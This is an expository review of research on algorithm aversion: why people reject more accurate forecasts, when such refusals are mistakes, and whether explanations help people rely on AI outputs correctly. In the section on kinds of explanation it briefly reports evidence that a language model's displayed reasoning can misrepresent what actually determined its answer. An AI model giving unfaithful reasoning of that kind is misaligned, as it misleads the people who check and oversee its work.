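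Dietvorst and Bharti found that, even when both options were models with the same average performance, participants favored the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast. They would also pay more to upgrade to it, although their expected earnings were the same. In other experiments, people chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. When the task was less predictable, the algorithm was exactly right less often, and people were more likely to choose their own predictions. This happened even among participants who recognized that the algorithm was better on average.

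Other evidence suggests the gamble is only part of the explanation. Irlenbusch cites experiments by Chevrier and colleagues (2024) in which delegation depended mainly on expected payoffs, not on how often or how badly the algorithm erred. In the larger of the 2015 airline experiments, 45% of the people who had seen the model perform and thought it more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast still bet on themselves.

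Dietvorst also suspects that people think a machine-learning algorithm is more likely to be nearly perfect than a fixed one with the same record. If so, the "machine learning" label in the art study may have worked by making a perfect answer seem more likely.

### Machines that treat everyone alike

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge traced patients' rejection of medical AI to a concern that it would neglect what is unique about them. A patient with this concern thinks the program is built for the average case and that she is an exception. She may be underestimating the program, which can consider many more details than a doctor has time for. But it can use only the details someone has entered, while a doctor can ask her for others.

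Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) replied in a commentary that patients prefer AI to a human provider as long as the AI is better. They also objected that researchers too often present aversion as though no advantage could make up for it. Qin and colleagues found in their review that people resist even a more capable AI where they want personal treatment. This supports Longoni and her co-authors, but the finding is based on only 27 effect sizes.

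Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) provide an indirect test in *Beyond algorithm aversion*. They ran nearly the same experiment on dating, where individuality matters a great deal, and on investment, where it matters less. Participants read descriptions of a human expert and an algorithm, then rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Averaged across all versions of the descriptions, the expert and the algorithm were equally good. The 210 people in the dating experiment averaged 3.5, a small but statistically significant lean towards the human. The 211 in the investment experiment averaged 3.75, which was not significantly different from the neutral midpoint of 4. A concern about uniqueness would produce this pattern, but the difference between the two averages is so small that it could easily be chance.

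### Wanting some control

An analyst may be willing to use a model but not to be bound by it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts a little. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test, or the ranks of American states by number of airline passengers. They learned that the model was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles for students or 4.3 ranks for states, then chose whether its forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. The experimenters varied how much participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

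| Study | Changes allowed | Chose the model | Average error, compared with the no-changes group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students, 288 people) | None | 32% | |
| | Up to 10 percentiles per forecast | 76% | Smaller |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Smaller |
| 2 (states, 1,040 people) | None | 47% | |
| | Up to 5 ranks per forecast | 75% | Slightly smaller (p = .097) |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 77% | About the same |
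| 3 (students, 816 people) | None | 47% | |
| | Up to 10 percentiles per forecast | 71% | Smaller |
| | Up to 5 percentiles per forecast | 71% | Smaller |
| | Up to 2 percentiles per forecast | 68% | Smaller |

Accuracy usually improved because more people used the model, which kept them from making very large errors. People who could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles changed it by only about 5 on average. But in Study 2, letting people change ten forecasts by any amount led more of them to use the model without improving accuracy, partly because the changes were large enough to make the model's forecasts worse. Limiting the size of each change seems safer than limiting the number of changes.

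In the third study, people seem to have valued having some say over the model's forecasts, even when their changes could achieve little. Almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust each forecast by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust it by up to 10. Moving every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would have cut the model's average error from 17.5 to 15.5 at best, and people would have earned the same bonus either way. This makes it less likely that people like adjustable forecasts simply because they expect to improve them. The design may have exaggerated the preference for adjustable forecasts, though, because people in the no-changes group had to type out a sentence stating that they would be unable to change the model's estimates.

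A fourth study, with 818 people, tested whether the effect lasts once people have seen their results. Some had to use the model's first ten forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them. When they chose a method for the next ten, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had not. In this second round, people who chose limited adjustments had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as those who chose the model alone (18.2). The average error was 20.3 for those who chose unlimited adjustments and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts.

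These experiments leave open whether people are especially reluctant to give up control to machines, because no participant could adjust a human expert's forecasts. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) compared the same people's willingness to delegate to an AI and to a human in two laboratory experiments with money at stake, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. If the experiments had offered only the AI, this reluctance would have looked like algorithm aversion.

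How much control matters depends on the decision. Schaap and colleagues varied whether the human expert and the algorithm gave participants the final say, and how good an outcome each promised. In the investment scenario, the promised return (3% or 21%) explained 20 to 26% of the variation in people's preferences, while the final say explained only 1 to 2%. The final say also had no significant effect when another 210 people had a real £1 to invest, but the two returns on £1 differ by only 18 pence, and few people would care about controlling a decision over so little money. In the dating scenario, the final say explained 13 to 15% of the variation, more than the accuracy of the match did. The average preference for the algorithm was 5.6 out of 7 when only the algorithm gave participants the final say, and 2.2 when only the human expert did.

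People would rather not make some decisions. In Hüholt and Szech's *Trusting machines with morality*, which reports two experiments with 5,639 participants, people facing a real moral decision delegated it more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. Irlenbusch attributes this to the chance to shift responsibility. Gogoll and Uhl reported in 2018 that people hesitate to delegate moral decisions to a machine, so the question isn't settled, but the newer result is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to give up control to machines.

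### Overrating one's own judgment

People who make a decision themselves instead of leaving it to an algorithm may think they will decide better. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) tested this by telling people how well they had actually done.

Participants acting as workers solved pattern puzzles, counted zeros in grids, and then did a "job" that mixed the two. Participants acting as managers saw the results of 20 workers and decided which candidate to hire from each pair, knowing each candidate's gender and scores on the first two tasks. One pair was selected at random, and the manager earned £2 if the candidate they chose from it had done better at the job. Managers could also leave the hiring to an algorithm, which predicted job performance from the same facts using a formula fitted to the results of at least 200 workers.

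The algorithm picked the better candidate 67% of the time and the managers 56%, so a typical manager who refused to delegate gave up about 22 pence. Only 34.1% delegated. The more correct hires managers believed they had made, the less likely they were to delegate. When managers received feedback on their own hiring, delegation rose to 49.8%. The increase was largest among those who had overestimated themselves, and it came from managers who stood to gain by delegating.

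This is good evidence that overconfidence causes some of the reluctance, because Dargnies and colleagues changed what managers knew about themselves and left the algorithm as it was. Overconfidence does not explain every manager's choice, however, as half still chose to decide for themselves after the feedback. Some of them were right to, but others may have wanted control or distrusted the formula.

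Confidence had the opposite association among workers, who could choose whether a manager or the algorithm would decide between them and a rival. Those who were more confident in their own performance were more likely to choose the algorithm. They may expect it to recognize their ability, whereas confident managers see it as an inferior substitute for themselves. The share of workers choosing the algorithm rose from 47% to 59% when they knew that it ignored gender.

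### Doubt or dislike

A person might also dislike using a machine, however good it is. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) adapts an economic model of gender discrimination to separate this dislike from doubts about the machine's ability.

In the model, an evaluator knows whether a human or an algorithm produced a piece of work and forms an imperfect impression of its quality. She also has a prior belief about how good work from that source usually is. Her estimate is a weighted average of the two:

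estimated quality = w × prior belief + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as quality becomes easier to see. From this estimate she subtracts a cost, which represents her dislike of the source. If a human's work and an algorithm's work make the same impression on her, the impression cancels out when she compares them, which leaves

aversion = w × (belief about humans − belief about algorithms) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

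Suppose an evaluator believes that human work is on average 2 points better on a ten-point scale, and she also dislikes algorithms more than humans by the equivalent of half a point. Let w be the weight she gives her belief about average quality when she judges a particular piece of work. If w is 0.5, she favors the human's work by 1.5 points. If clearer evidence reduces w to 0.1, the gap falls to 0.7. When she can see the quality exactly, w is 0 and only the half point of dislike remains. An experimenter can therefore make quality easier to judge and see whether aversion shrinks.

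Antoniou tested whether people trust answers less when they believe AI chatbots wrote them. In the experiment, 349 people in Britain each judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, earning £0.50 for every accurate judgment. All of them saw the same answers, but some were led to believe that economists had written them, some that AI chatbots had, and the rest did not know the source. Half the participants saw objective questions with clear mathematical answers, and half saw subjective questions about the likely effects of policies. The score was the number of answers a person judged correct minus the number judged incorrect. Answers attributed to economists scored 0.26 higher than those attributed to chatbots on the subjective questions and 0.12 lower on the objective ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance, so there was no measurable aversion to chatbots,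 and the results can't show whether such aversion comes from doubt or dislike.

This is weak evidence that people have neither. Antoniou calculates that the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect. Participants judged the subjective questions more accurately, by 1.18 answers out of five, although these were supposed to be harder to judge. They also had no reason to act on a dislike of chatbots, since they earned money for accuracy and never had to use a chatbot's answer. Antoniou acknowledges that aversion may be more relevant when people have to delegate.

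Works of art allow a cleaner test, because people can judge the quality for themselves. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Friedrichsen and colleagues (2026) in which listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human music until they learned where it came from, and then their appreciation and the price they would pay fell sharply. Doubt about the machine's ability can hardly explain this, since they had already heard the music. In Reich and colleagues' last study, of 800 participants, people rated the same picture as slightly more impressive when a curator had supposedly selected it than when an algorithm had (4.18 against 3.85 out of 7).

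Not everyone shares this dislike. Lane and colleagues (2025), also described by Irlenbusch, auctioned human-made and AI-made art and found that people would pay almost the same for both on average. Such an average can hide strong opposing preferences. People with a positive view of technology paid more for AI art when they knew its origin, while those hostile to AI more strongly preferred human work.

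### Which causes are about machines?

People may distrust machines in particular because they believe machines cannot learn, believe machines ignore what is unique about a person, or simply dislike machines as a source. Overconfidence and the wish to keep control would make people reluctant to delegate to anyone or anything else. A preference for near-perfect answers counts against any steady forecaster, including a cautious human, but it will count against models more often because they tend to be steadier.

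The general causes probably explain much of the aversion in experiments where the alternative is the participant's own judgment, as Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's comparison suggests. They cannot explain why people trusted an algorithm less than a psychologist with an identical record, because those people were not giving up a decision of their own. To help find out why an analyst rejects a model's forecasts, an employer could offer her equally accurate forecasts from a consultant. If she rejects those too, she probably isn't rejecting the model's forecasts because they come from a machine.

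## Is algorithm aversion a mistake?

People who choose the less accurate of two forecasters can expect worse results. The losses were small in the experiments, but they can be large in business. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) report a randomized experiment in which either a person or an algorithm underwrote each of 140,000 car loan applications. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit, with higher interest rates and a 6.8% lower incidence of default. Its advantage came mainly from complicated loans, where one might expect an experienced underwriter to be most useful, and from loans where underwriters' own interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. A lender that rejected such an algorithm out of distaste would give up substantial profit.

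Refusing an algorithm's output can be reasonable even when it leads to a worse result, if the person had good reason to doubt the output or had something else to lose by accepting it.

### Learning from errors

Dietvorst and colleagues illustrate algorithm aversion with a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She dismisses her own mistake but would hesitate to use her GPS again if it had made the same one. These reactions can both be reasonable, because how much an error should lower her opinion of a forecaster depends on what she believed beforehand.

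Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that a machine is always right and a 10% chance that it is right only 70% of the time. She expects it to be right in 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 70% = 97% of cases. She thinks there is a 90% chance that a person is right 80% of the time and a 10% chance that the person is right 70% of the time, so she expects the person to be right in 79% of cases. Then the machine and the person each make one error.

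A machine that is always right can't have made that error, so she now has to conclude that this one is right 70% of the time. The person's error tells her much less, since she expected errors from the person anyway. Someone who is right 80% of the time errs in 20% of cases, and someone who is right 70% of the time errs in 30%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence,

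chance that the person is right only 70% of the time = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/7

Her new estimate of the person's accuracy is therefore 6/7 × 80% + 1/7 × 70%, or about 78.6%.

| | Expected accuracy before the error | Expected accuracy after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 97% | 70% |
| Person | 79% | 78.6% |

The same error has lowered her estimate of the machine by 27 points and her estimate of the person by less than half a point, so she now prefers the person. Her reasoning is sound, but her starting belief that the machine was probably perfect was wrong. People who had not yet seen the 2015 model perform also badly overestimated it.

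This defence does not cover people who watched the machine and the person side by side and saw the machine do better. In the example, no run of successes could restore the driver's trust in the machine, because she allowed for nothing between perfection and 70%. Few people are that rigid. Suppose she moves five percentage points of her belief from "always right" to "right 90% of the time", and then watches 15 cases in which the machine is wrong once and the person three times. She should then expect the machine to be right 87% of the time and the person 79%, so she should choose the machine.

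The real difference in accuracy was smaller than that, and 15 cases are a noisy sample. But participants who had seen both forecasters rated the model as slightly more accurate than themselves on average, and most of them bet on themselves. Updating on the evidence can explain why someone has a low opinion of the model, but not why they would bet against the forecaster they rate higher.

Some evidence also suggests that people learn unevenly. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, gave practitioners two sales-type forecasts to use in preparing their own, one from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm. They found very little aversion overall, and they suspect that earlier experiments exaggerated it by asking people to abandon a forecast they had worked on. However, participants noticed when a human had the better record but often missed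 it when an algorithm did. The algorithm had to be ahead by much more before they saw it as better. If people were simply learning from performance, they should have noticed good records as readily as bad ones.

### Private information

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review began the long series of comparisons between experts and formulas, also supplied the standard argument for overriding a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor tells us that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation doesn't account for broken legs, so nobody sensible would stick with its prediction.

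The argument is sound, but it justifies fewer overrides than people make. On a yes-or-no question, an override either turns a wrong answer into a right one or does the reverse. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only in cases where the formula is wrong more than half the time. When a formula is right 90% of the time, people have to pick out cases where it is more than five times as likely to be wrong as usual. A broken leg meets that standard, but the impression that the professor looked tired this morning probably doesn't.

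*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators and an algorithm assessed applications together and made better decisions than either did alone. One of the researchers, Tian Lu, explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and that the gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its errors. Evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and more likely to be right, when its stated reasons seemed to contradict each other. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The evaluators' skill differed slightly from the one in Meehl's example, because they were partly spotting flaws in the algorithm's output rather than adding a fact it lacked.

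Other lending studies come closer to the broken-leg case. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they had gathered more "soft" information, which is hard to express in numbers. They added less when their own interests diverged from the lender's.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that most bail judges in a large American city did worse than an algorithm they frequently overrode. The judges saw the algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant before deciding. The researchers compared the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share. They held the share fixed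 because otherwise a lenient judge would look like a poor predictor. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, so the researchers estimated it from the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more people than others.

On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the rest, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also quicker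 to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

Most of the judges had private information, but it made their decisions worse, so having it was a poor guide to whether they should override the algorithm.

In two other field experiments, people set aside useful recommendations and gained little by it. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, in a city department whose inspectors choose which restaurants to visit. The inspectors ranked restaurants, and the city mixed their choices with those of two algorithms, one of which just averaged each restaurant's past violations. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violation points. Those picked by either algorithm averaged about five points more, equivalent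 to one additional serious violation. Yet inspectors were half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks as their own.

The inspectors may have had other aims, such as shorter journeys or visits to restaurants that were overdue for inspection. Glaeser and colleagues looked for improvements of this kind and found little sign of them. In the published version, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) conclude that inspectors overrode the lists partly to pursue other goals, but without improving outcomes. It would be wrong to call this distrust of machines, because the inspectors knew only that the city's data team had produced the extra names, and the city never told them that the team had used an algorithm. More likely, they trusted their own rules of thumb.

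*Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2023) describes the second experiment, which took place at Lead for Ghana, a charity that recruits teachers. Evaluators scored applicants' written answers from 1 to 6. For some applications, they then saw GPT-4's scores and could revise their own. For others, GPT-4's scores alone decided who went on to an interview. Awuah and colleagues found that full automation raised hiring success by 11 percentage points, or 73%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 26%. Evaluators who could see the AI's scores did no better than those who couldn't, because they systematically disregarded those scores, thinking the AI could not tell good teachers from bad ones.

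Evaluators committed to a score before they saw the AI's, which may have made this worse. Kotzian and colleagues think this order makes people cling to their own work. It also gave the evaluators a fair chance to notice anything the AI had missed, and they evidently didn't notice much.

### Accountability

An employee may reject good advice because she would be held accountable if it turned out to be wrong. Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied corporate IT support workers, who resolved some technical problems by hand and others with a machine-learning tool that listed the most likely solutions. Only workers with a moderate amount of experience did significantly better with the tool. The least and the most experienced both tended to ignore its correct suggestions, apparently for different reasons. Novices had trouble judging which suggestions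 were good. The most experienced workers were the best at this, but interviews suggest they felt more accountable for any unintended consequences of following the tool's advice.

Ignoring a more accurate tool could be rational. An experienced worker might resolve 85% of problems correctly on her own, while the tool is right 90% of the time. Her manager treats her own errors as ordinary mistakes, but sees errors she took from the tool as carelessness and penalizes them twice as heavily. Over 100 problems, she can expect 15 units of blame if she works alone and 20 if she follows the tool. She is right to ignore it, even though this leaves the company with five more unsolved problems. The company can correct this only by changing how it assigns blame.

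The fear of blame has some basis. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Shaffer and others, who found that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. Weitzner (2024) models a related incentive mathematically in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*. In the model, highly skilled workers sometimes have better information than the algorithm and should override it, so overriding becomes a sign of skill. Less skilled workers, who should always follow the algorithm, then override it too to look skilled, which protects their reputations but makes their forecasts worse.

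As an explanation of aversion in general, accountability is less convincing. The same interviews with IT veterans also point to a belief that they understood the company's systems better than the tool did, which is a much weaker excuse. Participants in Kotzian and colleagues' experiments presumed that their superiors were more sceptical of algorithms than they were themselves, but this did not affect how much they used the algorithm's forecasts. (A superior in a survey experiment can't fire anyone, so real employees might be more cautious.)

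Fear of blame can also make people more willing to follow an algorithm. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%, perhaps because judges who follow one are blamed less if the release goes badly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and her co-authors found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Whether accountability excuses refusing to follow an algorithm therefore depends on whether, in a given workplace, following it exposes a person to blame or shields her from it.

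### Shared errors

Even someone who accepts that an algorithm is more accurate than any one person might not want everyone to use it. A flawed algorithm repeats its mistake wherever people rely on it, while people's mistakes vary and can cancel out.

Take a panel of three reviewers who vote on whether a claim is valid. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

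0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The panel is therefore right about 90% of the time. Suppose all three members now have a system that is right 85% of the time. Each would do better by adopting its answer, but if they all did so, the panel's accuracy would fall to 85%. Irlenbusch describes experiments by Fügener and colleagues (2021) with a similar result, in which working with AI made individuals more accurate but their judgments less diverse, which reduced the benefit of combining them. Personalized advice could preserve some of that diversity.

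Shared errors can also matter when nobody combines the judgments. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 20% of creditworthy applicants, again independently. A creditworthy applicant who tries all five has about a 0.03% chance of being rejected by every one. If the lenders all adopt the same model, and it wrongly rejects 10%, the number of wrongful rejections halves, but one creditworthy applicant in ten can't get a loan from any of the five.

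These figures overstate the humans' accuracy, because people's errors are rarely independent. Reviewers often have the same training, and lenders look at the same credit files. If all three reviewers make the same mistakes, the panel is right only 80% of the time, and the system is more accurate. A flaw in a shared system is also easier to fix once somebody finds it, because one correction fixes it everywhere, while the judges' bad habits have to be corrected one judge at a time.

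The argument applies mainly to the organization that sets up the panel, which could have reviewers record their own judgments before they see the system's, or use several different systems. The argument does little to justify an individual's refusal to use the more accurate source, unless her independent judgment will be combined with other people's.

### When is a particular refusal an error?

We can't call a refusal a mistake without knowing what the person knew about the output and the alternative. The screeners in Ghana deprived the charity of a large improvement in hiring, but in the summer of 2023 they probably had little evidence that GPT-4 could recognize a promising teacher. Their judgment was wrong but may have been reasonable. The same refusal would be much harder to defend from someone who had read the results.

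Whether algorithm aversion is a mistake also depends on what the person stood to lose, which may differ from what her employer stood to lose. The IT veteran who gets twice as much blame for the tool's errors as for her own is sensible to rely on it less, even though this hurts the company. If her manager blamed her equally for both, she would not have this reason to avoid the tool.

Whether an analyst is wrong to reject a forecast also depends on how easily she could check it. If she doubts a sales forecast and could test it in five minutes, she shouldn't reject it untested, even if she knows nothing about the model's record. If checking would take as long as making her own forecast, rejecting it may be the efficient choice. If she can't check it at all, she can judge it only by the model's record, and if that record is good, she should usually accept the forecast.

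By this test, the clearest errors in the research come from the 2015 airline experiment. Some participants had watched the model perform and thought it more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, but still bet on themselves. The money depended only on accuracy, there was no forecast to check before they chose, and nobody would have blamed them for the model's mistakes. Their choice makes sense only if making the forecast themselves was worth more to them than the money they could expect to lose.

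## Do explanations help people rely on automated outputs correctly?

An analyst who sees only a forecast of 140 units has little basis for judging it. If the model also shows that most of the predicted rise comes from sales in March, she may remember that March had a one-off promotion and lower the forecast. If the rise comes from steady growth in repeat orders, she has a reason to keep it. Many researchers in explainable AI, the field that designs such explanations, have hoped that seeing why a system produced an output would help users tell good outputs from bad ones.

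In most experiments up to the early 2020s, explanations did not help people rely on automated outputs correctly. They often changed how many outputs people accepted without making them better at choosing which to accept. Explanations seem to help mainly when they make an output easier to check.

### Kinds of explanation

Some models are simple enough for a person to read in full. A formula for apartment prices might start from a fixed figure and add $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. A reader can see which features the formula uses and which it leaves out.

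Larger models have too many parts to read, so designers often explain one output at a time by highlighting the inputs that influenced it most. A program that labels a beer review as positive might highlight "crisp" and "refreshing". LIME, a popular method, finds these words by fitting a simple model that imitates the large one on inputs similar to the review. The highlights are therefore approximate and may differ from what the large model used.

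A written rationale gives reasons in sentences. Many language models also display their reasoning, the intermediate steps they generate before a final answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, cite earlier evidence that displayed reasoning can misrepresent the factors that determined the answer.

### Readable models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on the apartment formula, in which 3,800 people estimated what New York apartments had sold for. Some participants saw the formula along with its predictions, and others saw only the predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions gave the same predictions in almost every case. Any difference in behavior therefore came from how the researchers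 presented the formula.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions any more closely on ten ordinary apartments, although copying the model would have made everyone more accurate. Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the researchers had invented to make the model err. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see this corrected the inflated price less than people who could not (p = .003). A repeat with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth gave the same result.

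The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the strange floor plan. In their fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The formula also did no measurable harm in the third experiment, where people had estimated every price before they saw the model. Looking at each apartment first may have made them notice the odd ones.

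The formula was useful to the researchers, however. They could see its large figure for bathrooms, so they knew how to invent an apartment that the model would misprice. A readable model can help someone search for its general weaknesses even if it gives little help to someone pricing one apartment.

At a fashion company, a readable model led to the opposite error. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees who decided how many of each product to send to each store. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half the decisions, employees saw recommendations from a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they saw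 recommendations from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays, and was much harder to understand.

Employees overruled the readable model more often than the complex one. Where the two models performed about equally well, this led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. In interviews, employees described working out stories about why the simple average had gone wrong and then correcting it, which DeStefano and colleagues call "overconfident troubleshooting". The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the complex model. The researchers think employees accepted that model both because they knew this and because it was hard to question.

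So people corrected a readable model too little in one study and too much in the other. The formula let them see how the model calculated its prediction, but neither group could use it to find out what an apartment would sell for or how many handbags a store would sell. Explaining a formula also doesn't reliably make people accept it. Irlenbusch reports that acceptance did not rise when Dargnies and colleagues explained how a hiring algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics.

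### Highlights and written reasons

By 2020, several studies seemed to show that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that persuades people to accept more of such an AI's answers will raise their score, even if they can't tell which answers are wrong.

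Bansal and his co-authors therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. Explanations for the reviews were usually highlighted words, and those for the logic questions were arguments of one or two sentences. Each condition had about 100 people.

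On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw highlights. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations made people agree with the AI more in both cases. On the book reviews, however, people did 5% better with explanations when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews on their own, which may have taught them to be wary of it.

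The logic questions show how an explanation can mislead. When the AI chose a wrong option, participants saw a competent argument for it. The researchers had taken the argument for each correct option from a test preparation book and written arguments in the same style for the incorrect ones, because no automated method of the time could write reasonable ones. Language models can now write competent-sounding arguments in seconds.

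Participants' opinions of the help were also a poor guide to its value. In one version, the researchers chose the highlights by hand and added a counter-argument when the AI was unsure. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw this version found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The group that saw the highlights was not significantly more accurate, however.

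Highlights can also lower trust. Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner (2020) asked people to classify film reviews with an AI's help. According to Irlenbusch, highlighting keywords or showing confidence scores could reduce trust when the model's logic looked strange to people. *Do we trust AI more if it’s more transparent?*, the Berlin School of Economics' summary of the study, reports that transparency often failed to help people recognize wrong predictions, where lower trust might have been useful. It adds that they made up to six times more mistakes by following wrong predictions than by ignoring right ones.

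### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that earlier experiments had mostly used explanations that were not worth checking. Checking an answer is attractive only if it takes much less effort than doing the task. Reading an explanation of the answer to a comprehension question, for example, takes about as much effort as answering the question.

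One experiment used mazes with four exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were in a pilot study. To see why the difficulty of the maze should matter, suppose that finding the right exit is worth 10 minutes of effort to a participant, and that she needs 5 minutes to solve a hard maze herself. If she accepts the AI's answer unchecked, her expected net benefit is 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes. If she ignores the AI and solves the maze, it is 10 − 5 = 5 minutes.

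Now suppose the AI draws its route on the maze, and tracing the route takes her half a minute. One time in five the route runs through a wall, and she then has to solve the maze herself. Checking is worth

10 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 5 = 8.5

which is slightly better than accepting the answer unchecked. The same arithmetic covers other mazes and explanations:

| Maze and explanation | Accept unchecked | Solve it herself | Check, and solve if the route fails |
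|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (5 minutes to solve), exit named only | **8** | 5 | Not possible |
| Hard, written directions (2 minutes to follow) | **8** | 5 | 7 |
| Hard, drawn route (0.5 minutes to trace) | 8 | 5 | **8.5** |
| Easy (0.5 minutes to solve), exit named only | 8 | **9.5** | Not possible |
| Easy, drawn route (0.25 minutes to trace) | 8 | 9.5 | **9.65** |

On the easy maze, she has no reason to accept an unchecked answer with or without the drawing, so the drawing should not affect over-reliance. On the hard maze, the drawing should reduce over-reliance, but written directions should not. Higher stakes should also reduce over-reliance. If the right exit were worth 30 minutes to her, solving a hard maze herself would be worth 25, slightly more than the 24 she could expect from accepting the answer unchecked.

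The five studies had 731 participants in all. Drawing the route did not measurably change how often people accepted a wrong exit on mazes of 10 by 10 squares, but it reduced this over-reliance on mazes of 50 by 50. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected the drawing to help on mazes of 25 by 25, but it did not, perhaps because these were still too easy. Written directions, such as "left, left, up, right", were no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw that version.

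Explanations were unusually well suited to the maze task. Whenever the AI named a wrong exit, its route crossed a wall, so anyone who traced the route could find the error. The explanation for a wrong sales forecast, by contrast, may have no visible flaw.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They listed 29 tasks from published studies and asked whether people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better without the explanations. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations knowing how the studies had turned out, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

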